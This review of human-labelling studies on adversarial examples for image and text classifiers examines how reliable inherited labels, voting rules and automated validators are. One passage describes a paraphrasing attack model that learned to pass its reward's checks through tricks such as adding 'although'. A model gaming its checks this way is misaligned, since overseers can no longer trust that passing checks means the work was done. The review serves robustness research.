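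The 727 images are also specific to this classifier, since attacking the same photographs through another classifier would alter them differently. Researchers who want to exclude invalid images would have to relabel each new classifier's failures. No one relabeled the 7,371 images that the classifier got right, so the study measured the inherited label's precision but not its recall.

### Larger changes and generated images

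AutoAttack's limit excludes many changes that don't change a picture's class, such as different lighting. Attacks without such a limit often use a generative model to keep the picture realistic. Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues (2023) tested one such attack, ScoreAG, in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation*. ScoreAG uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, and steers the steps towards pictures that a classifier gets wrong. It can alter an existing photograph or draw a new picture of a requested class.

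Kollovieh and colleagues recruited 60 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to label 200 images in the CIFAR-10 classes. The participants could also answer "Other / I don't know", and a majority vote decided the label. There were 50 images of each kind:

| Kind of image | Classifier gave the original or requested class | People gave the original or requested class |
|---|---|---|
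| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Generated images, no attack | 94% | 94% |
| Altered photographs | 2% | 94% |
| Generated images, with attack | 0% | 70% |

Nearly all the altered photographs were real classifier failures, but 30% of the apparent failures on generated images were not. Part of the reason is probably how Kollovieh and colleagues selected the images. Even without an attack, people did not see the requested class in 6% of the generator's pictures. For the attack, the researchers kept only pictures that the classifier labelled differently from the request. An accurate classifier would also do this when the generator drew the wrong thing, so the selection collected the generator's mistakes along with the classifier's. The steering may also have pushed some pictures towards the attack's target class. The 70% rate of real failures on generated images is a rough figure because it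 comes from only 50 images, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%.

*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) used StyleGAN, an image generator with separate controls for a picture's broad look (such as the camera angle or the furniture in a bedroom) and its fine detail. The attack starts from an ordinary generated picture and adjusts one set of controls in small steps until the classifier errs, usually after two to fifteen steps. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 4,800 pictures of scenes, cars and cats, and the majority vote matched the intended class for 99.2% of them. The share was 99.7% for changes to fine detail and 98.7% for changes to the broad look, which made a few pictures unrecognisable.

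Poursaeed and colleagues also asked workers whether pictures were real or generated. Workers judged 74.7% of the unaltered generated pictures to be real, compared with 74.3% after changes to detail and 70.8% after changes to the broad look. The attack thus made the pictures only slightly less realistic. But about a quarter of them looked artificial even before the attack, although almost everyone could name what they showed.

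Matyasko and Chau (2018), in *Improved Network Robustness with Adversary Critic*, argue that a classifier should be confused only by images that would confuse a person, and they trained one to meet that standard. They wanted a successful attack to change the label a person would give the image. During training, a second network (the "critic") tries to tell altered images of handwritten digits from genuine images of the digit the attack is aiming for. The classifier learns to make the critic fail, so that an attack can succeed only by making the image look like that digit.

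To test the result, they attacked several classifiers with no limit on the size of the change, stopping only when the classifier was as confident in the nearest other digit as it had been in the original. Mechanical Turk workers then labelled the 10,000 altered test digits in 400 batches, with one worker per batch. For the simpler of two network designs, workers still saw the original digit in 98.7% of the images made against an undefended classifier. The share was 77% after ordinary adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on altered images that keep their old labels. With the critic, workers saw the original digit in 10% of the images and the attack's target digit in 88%. The second design gave similar results.

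Matyasko and Chau count this as a success for their defence. An evaluation using inherited labels would still record every one of these images as a failure, with a precision of about 10%.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Images | Labels per image | Rule | Share that kept the original or intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2,629 altered photographs | 3 people and GPT-4 | Two of four, or one confident person | 72% |
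| Kollovieh and colleagues | 50 altered photographs | 60 people | Majority | 94% |
| Kollovieh and colleagues | 50 generated images | 60 people | Majority | 70% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | 4,800 generated pictures | 3 people | Majority | 99.2% |
| Matyasko and Chau, undefended | Altered digits | 1 person | Single answer | 97–99% |
| Matyasko and Chau, with critic | Altered digits | 1 person | Single answer | 7–10% |

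The robustness of the attacked classifier seems to matter most. Matyasko and Chau kept the digits, the attack and the labelling procedure the same and varied only the training, which moved the share from almost all to almost none. A fragile classifier errs after changes that people barely notice, while a robust one switches its answer only after larger changes, which are more likely to add features of another class. With the critic, the attack had to change an image by an average of 58% of its magnitude, compared with 17% for the undefended classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues report that a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues found something similar with photographs, which fooled people more easily when the attack was made against a network that had first been made robust.

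The inherited label loses precision as classifiers improve. Real failures become rarer, and successful attacks have to change more of the image, which raises the false-positive rate.

An attack's description doesn't reliably show how much it changes an image. ScoreAG is called unrestricted, but its altered photographs were an average Euclidean distance of 0.68 from the originals, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. AutoAttack's limit of 8 steps per value sounds strict, but each image has 3,072 values, so the total distance can reach about 1.7.

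The kind of picture probably matters too. A large picture of a bedroom contains many clues to what it shows, so people can still recognize it when several are removed. A CIFAR-10 photograph contains few clues, and in images of digits, adding a single stroke at the top of a "1" turns it into a "7".

The voting rule can change the result even when the answers stay the same. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people gave the original label 64% of the time on average, yet 72% of the images passed as valid. Suppose an image looks equally like a dog and a horse, and each of the four labellers picks one at random. At least two of them will pick the original class 69% of the time, which is enough for the image to count as valid. A larger panel with an "I don't know" option would be more likely to reveal the doubt, because people who can't tell wouldn't have to guess.

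### When the class changes but the answer does not

The "3" that Tramèr and colleagues turned into a "5" is what they call an invariance-based adversarial example for any classifier that still answers "3". In general, for an image x that the classifier labels correctly, it is an altered image x* such that

f(x*) = f(x), o(x*) ≠ o(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε,

where people can still assign x* to some class. Inherited labels hide all such errors.

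To make such images, Tramèr and colleagues wrote a program that takes a handwritten digit, finds the most similar training digit of another class (after small rotations and shifts), and alters the original to look more like it, within the limit ε. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Because human labels are expensive, the team made one set of images and used it for every classifier. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image chose the same new digit.

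When each pixel could change by at most 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program changed the label of 37% of its images, and the researcher who edited by hand changed the label of 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the shares were 21% and 26%.

Tramèr and colleagues used the images to test a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2019 that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could make this classifier give a label other than the original. The classifier matched the inherited label on 96% of the program's 100 images, but it matched the human labels on only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). It matched the human labels on 12% of the hand-made images, about the rate expected from random guessing.

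The proof is still correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays constant, so if people now see a different digit, the classifier must be wrong. To claim from such a certificate that the classifier is correct, someone has to show that people would keep the original label for every image within the limit. Relabelling a sample cannot show that, but a few images on which people change their answer are enough to disprove it.

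Human labels also reversed the usual ranking of classifiers. Among the program's images whose label had changed at the 0.4 limit, an undefended classifier agreed with people on 51%, while five robust classifiers agreed on 8% to 27%. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an earlier study with a very similar design, also found that more robust classifiers agreed with people less often on such images. These results show that a classifier can score better on inherited labels by ignoring differences that matter. The undefended classifier still fails easily under ordinary attacks, so the results don't show that it is better overall.

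Both studies used only handwritten digits, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues reported only early signs of the problem in CIFAR-10, when pixels changed by 25 to 32 steps out of 255. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues found deceptive images within the benchmark's usual limit of 8 steps. Their classifier changed its answer on these images, as people did. But a classifier trained to keep the same answer for any change within that limit would mislabel the images, and the benchmark would count its answers as correct.

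Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, examines a more extreme case. The attack changes the image drastically while keeping the classifier's answer fixed, until the object looks like coloured noise. The classifier still names the original object with almost complete confidence. If nobody can recognise the image, it lies outside the oracle's domain and the answer is neither right nor wrong, but scoring it against the label inherited from the original image counts it as correct.

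Whether people really can't recognise these images is still poorly measured. Borji could not collect answers from a large crowd and mainly used a second, independently trained network as a stand-in. On CIFAR-10 images with changes as large as the image content itself, that network recognised 48.5%, against 100% for the attacked classifier. Random noise of the same overall size cut the second network's score to about 15%. A pilot with five people suggested that people do worse than the attacked classifier, but it was too small to compare the two kinds of change. The second network's score shows how well the answer carries over to another machine, which may differ from how well people recognise the images.

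### How reliable the labellers are

Errors that people make on clean images will also appear in their labels for altered ones, but this has little effect for digits. In the study by Tramèr and colleagues, everyone who saw a given unaltered digit agreed on its label for 98 of 100 digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. Matyasko and Chau collected only one answer per image, but workers gave the original digit for 97% to 99% of the adversarial images made against their undefended classifier. Careless answers can therefore explain only a small part of the changes recorded for the robust classifiers. One worker per image is enough to estimate a rate over thousands of digits, but not to confirm a particular counterexample.

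Photographs are harder, and the three people who labelled the 2,629 images, unlike the crowd workers in other studies, belonged to the research group, knew the dataset and knew that an attack had altered the images. Their web page showed a running score of their accuracy and their agreement with the classifier. This feedback could teach labellers to recognise what an image originally showed despite the alterations, in which case outsiders would have found even more invalid images. It could also make labellers second-guess what they saw. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the panel was small, and put some of the images online as a quiz so that others could add to the estimate.

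The order of presentation can also bias labels, because someone who has just seen the original photograph may recognise it in the altered copy. Kollovieh and colleagues therefore showed the adversarial images before the unaltered ones. Bartoldson and colleagues also showed the clean version second.

Viewing time affects the answer as well. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people images for about 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. The participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The changes to the images, at 32 steps out of 255, were visible but small enough that an unhurried viewer would still see the original class. The researchers added a layer that imitates the blurring in the human eye to each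 of ten neural networks, then built the changes to fool all ten at once.

These changes influenced people's choices. Two controls help rule out the simpler explanation that any visible change makes an image harder to recognise. In one, the researchers turned the change upside down before adding it, so that it was just as strong but no longer fitted the picture. In the other, participants had to choose between two wrong answers. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog, which tests whether the change makes them more likely to choose "dog".

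According to Bartoldson and colleagues, images made against ordinary networks fool people only under time pressure, while images made against robust networks can fool them even with extra time. Labelling studies should therefore let people look for as long as they like, unless the claim is about hurried viewers such as drivers. Untimed viewing need not take long. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), observers who had first seen unaltered objects for 40 or 150 milliseconds took 2 seconds on average once the time limit was removed, and the paper describes the untimed task as very easy.

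Testing whether people notice an alteration requires a different experiment. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022), 50 Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of images shown one after the other. Each original and its altered version appeared together in both orders, and each also appeared paired with itself. A worker who guessed or always gave the same answer would be right half the time. Every tenth trial used two obviously different pictures to check that workers were paying attention.

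### What a human label establishes

The study of hurried viewers raises the problem of how to define an error. If the correct label is whatever people say, people can never be wrong, and nobody could make an adversarial example for them. Elsayed and colleagues therefore judged viewers' answers against an inherited label, the one people had given the clean image. They assumed that their changes to the image were too small to alter its true class.

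They also point out that an altered image is no longer a photograph of any real scene, so its true class is hard to determine. If the task is to say what the picture looks like, a panel with enough time to look can decide the label, and a horse that everyone now sees as a dog should be labelled "dog". If the task is to say what the camera photographed, the answer is still "horse", and both the people and the classifier are wrong. A human label can support a claim that the classifier failed at the first task, but for the second the researcher also needs a record of what was photographed.

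People may disagree even on the first task. In another of their attacks, which limited the number of changed pixels, Tramèr and colleagues found no 70% majority for between 11 and 18 of 100 images (the exact number is unclear because the published counts add up to 107). They did not count these as changed labels. If a study uses a simple majority vote and reports only the winner, a label that wins by 31 votes to 29 looks the same as a unanimous one.

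A split vote among human labelers can still show that a classifier is wrong. If half the panel sees a dog and half sees a horse, there is little basis for calling either answer an error, but a classifier that answers "truck" is wrong in everyone's judgement. Studies that publish the full vote count for each image, rather than only the winning label, let readers tell these cases apart.

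## Experiments in which people relabel adversarial text

An attack can change an image too slightly for the eye to detect, but *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) points out that two different strings of words are never indistinguishable. An attacker who wants to keep the original text's label therefore has to claim that the new text means the same thing. Researchers have mostly used software to judge this, and several groups have since asked people to check the software's judgements.

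### How a word-substitution attack works

Most attacks on text classifiers replace words with supposed synonyms. *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Meng and Wattenhofer, 2020) describes a typical procedure. The program blanks out each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. It then takes the word that caused the largest fall and replaces it with the synonym that brings the text closest to the boundary between the classes. If the classifier's answer has not changed, the program moves on to another word.

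In one film review, the program had to change only one word. Replacing "tedious" with "wordy" lowered the classifier's confidence that the review was negative from 99% to 40%. The edited review is a real counterexample. A reader would still call it negative, because the reviewer also calls the film very ordinary and is glad to have missed it at the cinema.

*TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows how the same method can go wrong. An attack called IGA changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic". The classifier's label switched from negative to positive, and the software recorded a successful attack, even though the new sentence was positive and the classifier was right.

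Three kinds of automated proxy are supposed to prevent such cases. The first compares the old and new words by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each word's use. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. Some attacks use embeddings that researchers have adjusted to move synonyms together and antonyms apart. The second proxy, a sentence encoder, turns each whole text into one list of numbers and compares the lists in the same way. The third is a grammar checker such as LanguageTool, which applies thousands of handwritten rules.

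None of these proxies checks the label. IGA limits only the distance between word embeddings and the share of words it changes. "Amateurish" and "enthusiastic" were close enough to pass, perhaps because an amateur can also be an enthusiast. A grammar checker would not have flagged the substitution, because the new sentence is grammatical.

### What readers make of the altered texts

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) made the broadest comparison of attacks. They ran nine word-substitution attacks against classifiers trained on film and service reviews, and recruited 378 adults to read the results. About half came through Prolific and the rest through university networks and public advertisements. Each participant first read five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time and in mixed order. For each text, they said whether it was positive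 or negative and whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they saw other altered texts beside the originals and rated how well each one kept the original's meaning, from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

| Attack | Given the dataset's label | Suspected of alteration | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
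| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% | – |

The last five attacks in the table, from PWWS to CLARE, scored significantly below the unaltered texts. The differences for the other four were not significant, but the samples were small. FGA's 84.2% comes from about 100 answers, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 77% to 91%.

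Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28.14% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. That overstates the effect of the attacks, because participants also disagreed with the dataset on 11.22% of the unaltered texts. Some short reviews are ambiguous, some dataset labels are wrong, and some participants answer carelessly. The attacks account for the difference, about 17 percentage points.

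Even those 17 points have more than one reading. Suppose the attacks completely reversed the sentiment of a share f of the texts and left the rest alone, and participants made their usual 11% of errors on both. Then

(1 − f) × 0.888 + f × 0.112 = 0.719,

which makes f about 22%. Suppose instead that the attacks turned some texts into nonsense, so that participants had to guess and were right half the time. About 44% of the texts would then have to be nonsense to produce the same result. The survey cannot distinguish these cases because it offered only "positive" and "negative". The difference matters because, as with altered images, the classifier was right about a reversed text but neither right nor wrong about a meaningless one.

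Participants did little better than chance on the texts from BAE and CLARE. Both attacks find replacements with a masked language model, which predicts words that would fit a gap in a sentence. Words with opposite meanings often fit the same gap. Asthana and colleagues print examples in which BAE changed "dissatisfied" to "satisfied" in one review and "rotten" to "fresh" in another. TextFooler, FGA and IGA limit the distance between word embeddings and kept the label much more often.

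BAE and CLARE also raised less suspicion than most of the other attacks, presumably because a word that fits the gap reads smoothly. A researcher who tested only whether the texts looked natural would therefore have preferred two of the attacks that most often cause a text to lose its original label. By contrast, participants suspected alteration in 64% of Kuleshov's texts but gave the original label to 87% of them, so most are still fair tests of a sentiment classifier.

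The grammar checker, LanguageTool, did not match people's judgements either. Participants reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while LanguageTool found errors in 17.7%. As an attack changed more words, LanguageTool found more errors and people reported fewer.

Before the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, most human checks were run by the people who had designed the attack, usually with fewer than ten raters. Meng and Wattenhofer, for example, concluded from their own evaluation that people find their altered texts hard to recognise. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that every attack they tested raised far more suspicion than unaltered text. Some of this suspicion may come from swapping single words, whether a person or a program does it. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers tried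 to fool a classifier under restrictions similar to those on automated attacks, and succeeded about half the time. Other crowd workers found their texts about as natural and grammatical as those from four automated attacks.

### Setting the threshold by human judgement

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set a minimum similarity score. They first asked people whether the changes made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved the meaning of a passage, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the researchers' pass mark of 4 ("agree").

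They then looked for thresholds at which people would agree, and arrived at a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the swapped words and 0.98 between the whole texts. TextFooler had required only 0.5 between words. With the stricter thresholds and a grammar checker built into its search, TextFooler succeeded far less often:

| Dataset | Success before | Success after | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after |
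|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp service reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI sentence pairs | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in success rate. On the Yelp reviews, removing it raised the success rate from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the sentence threshold raised the rate to 22.9%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to only 5.8%.

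Morris and colleagues conclude that language classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. This holds under their strict thresholds, but the study does not show how many valid counterexamples those thresholds rejected. A counterexample only has to keep its original label, and a text can lose part of its meaning while keeping its sentiment. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people gave TextFooler's ordinary output the original label 85.9% of the time, although they rated its preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4. If the 85.9% figure is right, most of the attacks that the thresholds eliminated had exposed real errors, so the thresholds would have raised precision slightly and cut recall severely.

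The thresholds also affect which attack looks stronger. TextFooler's designers had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but TextFooler had also used a looser word threshold, so the comparison mixed the quality of the search with the leniency of the threshold. Morris and colleagues ran both search methods on the same 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes reviews under the same rules. Under TextFooler's rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded on 95.0% and TextFooler's on 91.1%. Under the strict rules, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%, a gap small enough to be chance. GeneticAttack needed more than 40 times as many queries to the classifier.

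### How many examples survive human filtering

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, used human labels to build a test set. They applied a range of attacks to five standard language tasks, including judging the sentiment of a review and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Mechanical Turk workers first practised on 20 ordinary examples with feedback and had to get at least 85% right. Five workers who had passed then labelled each adversarial example. They kept an example only if at least four of the five workers agreed and the majority label matched the original.

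The paper's abstract states that around 90% of the generated examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but the details in the paper do not support that figure. Software discarded 60% to 80% of the examples before anyone read them, because they failed to fool two other classifiers or because the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. An example that fools only one classifier can still be a valid counterexample for that classifier. Of the examples that people read, 30% to 40% were rejected because the annotators disagreed, and another 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label. Between a third and a half passed, so the inherited label was unreliable for more than half of the texts that people checked.

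The workers' agreement on the unfiltered examples was poor. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters after correcting for chance, averaged 0.26 for the sentiment task and 0.11 for deciding whether a sentence answers a question. After filtering, kappa rose to 0.52 and 0.44, partly because the filter removed the examples on which the workers disagreed.

TextBugger, an attack that uses deliberate misspellings such as "fo01ish" for "foolish", had the highest overall success rate after filtering and the best agreement among workers. Readers easily correct such spellings, so the text keeps its meaning even though the change is obvious. Synonym attacks are designed to be less noticeable, but they are more likely to change the correct label.

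ELECTRA, a leading language model of the time, averaged 93 on the ordinary tasks and 42 on the finished adversarial set. This result supports a firmer claim than a raw attack success rate because at least four people had agreed on the answer to each filtered example. However, the researchers did not filter examples with added distractions, such as random web addresses, because they accepted these as valid by definition. They also selected examples that fooled three particular classifiers, so the score of 42 is not an estimate of how often ELECTRA would fail under attack in general.

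### Why the rates cannot be ranked across studies

For TCAB, Asthana and colleagues generated 1.5 million successful attacks with twelve methods against three classifiers, and had people check a sample of 5,581. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each text from 1 to 5 for sentiment or for toxicity. A positive review kept its label if its median rating was above 3, a negative review if its median was below 3, and an abusive comment if its median toxicity rating was above 3. Overall, 67.6% of the sampled texts kept their labels.

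The average combines two tasks with very different results. About 81% of abusive comments stayed abusive on each of three datasets, but the sentiment label stayed the same in only 48% to 52% of cases. The paper's examples suggest that this is because an abusive comment often contains several insults, so others remain when an attack garbles or softens one, while the sentiment of a short review may depend on a single adjective. The workers rated only altered texts, so there is no baseline like the 88.78% in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, and some of the labels that changed may have been doubtful before the attack.

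Five attacks appear in both studies:

| Attack | Dyrmishi and colleagues, reviews | Asthana and colleagues, SST-2 film reviews | Asthana and colleagues, IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 62% | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 43% | 41% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 48% | 57% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 52% | 49% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 31% | 45% |

Nearly all of TextFooler's texts kept their label in one study, but fewer than half did in the other. Each TCAB percentage rests on at most 90 texts, so its margin of error is 10 points or more, but the gap between the studies is far larger, at over 40 points. The attacks also rank differently, since TextFooler led PSO by 22 points among the 378 readers but had no such lead in TCAB.

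This disagreement makes it unclear what kind of counterexamples Morris and colleagues removed with their strict thresholds. Most were false if TextFooler's usual output keeps its label only 43% of the time, but most were real if the figure is 86%.

Part of the gap probably comes from the rating scale. Suppose five people read a muddled version of a negative review, and two find it slightly negative while three can't tell. On TCAB's scale they answer 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. The median is 3, so the label counts as lost. If the same five people have to choose between positive and negative, the first two choose negative and the others guess, so on average 70% of the answers match the original label. An attack that mainly produces muddled text will therefore seem to preserve far fewer labels under TCAB's rule. The texts also differed. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, selected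 to cover a range of changes up to 40% of the words, whereas the IMDB reviews in TCAB average 231 words.

The rule for combining readers' answers can by itself change a result by 20 percentage points. If each reader independently gives the original label 80% of the time, counting individual answers gives 80%, taking the majority of five gives 94%, and requiring at least four of five to give that label, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 74%.

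The wording of the question also matters. Morris and colleagues object to earlier studies that asked people how "similar" two texts were, because readers may call two sentences similar when they differ by one word, even if that word reverses the meaning. They asked instead whether the changes preserved the meaning. A third option is to ask for the sentiment of the altered text on its own. Participants in the 2023 survey answered both the meaning and sentiment questions. They gave Kuleshov's texts the original label 87% of the time but scored them only 2.09 out of 4 for preserving meaning.

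In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) trained a paraphrasing model to rewrite whole sentences so that a classifier would misjudge them. Three of the researchers then compared 41 sentences of financial news with versions produced by their own attack and by the strongest competing one, without knowing which attack had produced each version. They saw the original and altered sentences together and marked whether the sentiment was the same from an investor's viewpoint. By majority vote, their own attack had kept the label in 59% of cases and the competitor in 50%.

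All of these sentences had already passed automated checks. One model estimated the probability that the new sentence contradicted the old one, which had to be below 20%. Another required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, and a third judged whether the sentence was acceptable English. Measured against the annotators' judgments, the combined checks therefore had a precision of only 50% to 59%. Roth and colleagues had rewarded their model during training for passing these checks, and it learned ways around them, such as softening a sentence by opening with "although" or closing with "nonetheless", which the researchers had to add a rule against. Before this training, the paraphrasing model kept the label every time but fooled the classifier far less often.

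*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) recommends reporting a "real" success rate, which counts an attack only if human annotators judge that it preserved the meaning. For the financial sentences, this rate can be roughly estimated by multiplying each reported success rate by the share of labels kept. The competing attack had succeeded on 91% of sentences, and the trained model on about 80% with the settings used for the human check. Multiplying lowers these rates to 46% and 47%, which eliminates the competing attack's lead. Both figures are imprecise because the sample was 41 sentences. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, multiplying also underestimates the trained model's success rate, because the model offers many versions of each sentence.

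Roth and colleagues warn that such rates vary widely between papers because of the instructions, the strictness of the raters, the recruitment platform and the dataset. Their 59% therefore doesn't show whether their attack is better or worse than TextFooler, which has rates of both 86% and 43%. Comparing two attacks requires the same people to label both sets of texts under the same rule. Language skill seems to be one of the less important factors, at least for sentiment. In the 2023 survey, participants with limited, professional and native English gave the dataset's label to 72.4%, 72.6% and 70.7% of the altered texts, respectively.

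### When the annotator asks a language model

These rates measure human judgment only if a person read the text. If a crowd worker pastes it into a chatbot and copies the answer, the label comes from a machine but will be reported as human. This was hardly practical for workers in the studies up to 2022, because ChatGPT became public only in November of that year. Today it takes a few seconds, and workers who earn a few cents per answer have an obvious incentive to save time this way.

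The wording that misleads the classifier under test may also mislead the chatbot. If so, the worker reports "positive" for a review that is still clearly negative, and the study discards a real counterexample, as it would if it used a model judge that made the same mistakes as the classifier. The risk is greatest for attacks that fool many different models, the kind Wang and colleagues selected.

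A majority vote gives limited protection against these shared mistakes. Suppose 40% of workers copy their answers from the same chatbot, and everyone else labels correctly. If five randomly chosen workers label a text that misleads the chatbot, there is a 32% chance that at least three of them will copy the wrong answer and make the majority label wrong.

The usual quality controls don't detect workers who get their labels from a chatbot. Dyrmishi and colleagues required their Prolific participants to have an approval rate of at least 80% and to pass two attention checks, but a capable chatbot would help a worker pass such checks. Unaltered texts are also a poor control, because chatbots label ordinary reviews well. A panel of chatbot users could agree closely with the dataset's labels on the original texts and much less on the altered ones, as honest readers would if the attack had damaged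 the meaning. A better control is a set of altered texts that current chatbots are known to misread but that supervised readers label easily. Workers who repeatedly give the chatbot's wrong answer on those texts are probably not reading them.

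## Image validators and quality metrics compared with human panels

Some automated proxies, such as validators and quality metrics, examine the altered image instead of copying the original image's label. Validators are anomaly detectors that screen test images, and quality metrics score how good or natural an image looks. Neither identifies the object in the image, so even a validator that matched human judgments perfectly could not show that the classifier's answer was wrong.

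### How an autoencoder validator works

The two validators that Riccio and Tonella tested, DAIV and SelfOracle, both rely on a variational autoencoder. This is a pair of neural networks that learn from the classifier's own training images. The encoder E compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, and the decoder D rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to record every pixel, so the networks come to depend on regularities in the training images and rebuild unfamiliar pictures less accurately. SelfOracle accepts an image if the rebuilding error is below a threshold t:

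‖x − D(E(x))‖ ≤ t.

To choose the threshold t, SelfOracle fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the errors on the training images, and the tester picks an acceptable false-alarm rate. Riccio and Tonella picked 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject about one ordinary image in 10,000. DAIV's score combines the average and spread that its decoder returns for each pixel. Setting DAIV's threshold also requires a second set of images that clearly do not belong, such as pictures of clothes for a classifier of handwritten digits. DAIV uses the threshold that best separates the two sets.

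*Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), which introduced DAIV, also built the autoencoder into the search for test images, so that the search favours images the autoencoder rates as probable. The resulting images are valid by the autoencoder's standard, but such a search also favours any meaningless image that the autoencoder rates highly.

### Agreement with 220 assessors

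Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on handwritten digits, house numbers and photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change values inside a generative model. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing, bends its curves and turns it back into pixels.

All the images had fooled the classifier. Two of 220 Mechanical Turk workers looked at each image and either chose a class for it or said that it belonged to none. The table gives the percentage of images for which a validator's result matched the workers' judgment, excluding images where the two workers disagreed about validity.

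| Generator | Digits: DAIV | Digits: SelfOracle | House numbers: DAIV | House numbers: SelfOracle | ImageNet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 11% | 16% | 46% | 75% | 90% |
| DLFuzz | 40% | 100% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| Sinvad | 98% | 100% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Feature Perturbations | 91% | 99% | 80% | 81% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 96% | 100% | 39% | 38% | – |

Average agreement with people is 78%, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But a validator that accepted every image would have done better, because people accepted most of them. According to the published counts, workers agreed with each other on 914 images and judged 819 of them valid. Accepting everything would have matched their judgment on 90% of those images, or 88% when averaged by dataset as in the study.

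The validators missed most of the 95 invalid images. DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle 29. Most of these rejected images were house numbers from DeepJanus, where both validators rejected almost everything, valid or not. Among the other 65 invalid images, DAIV rejected 10 and SelfOracle none.

Validators reject valid images when features that don't affect the label differ from the training data. Every handwritten digit in the training data has a black background, and DLFuzz adds noise that turns parts of the background slightly grey. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that people could read. DeepJanus turns colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white outlines, which look nothing like the training photographs. People agreed on 76 of these images and recognised a digit in 46 of them. Both validators rejected all 46.

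Both validators accept meaningless images when the textures are familiar, because ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it learns to rebuild almost any picture from edges and patches. They passed all 20 of Sinvad's ImageNet images, including some that people saw as an incoherent jumble. DAIV also used celebrity portraits as its out-of-distribution examples. The autoencoder rebuilt many of these well too, so no threshold separated them from ImageNet photographs.

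The 11% for DeepXplore reflects both kinds of error, since DAIV rejected 65 of the 75 digits that people considered valid and accepted all 18 that they considered invalid. DeepXplore's brightness effect had turned some digits almost entirely white or black, and a nearly uniform image is probably easy to rebuild.

### Valid images with the wrong label

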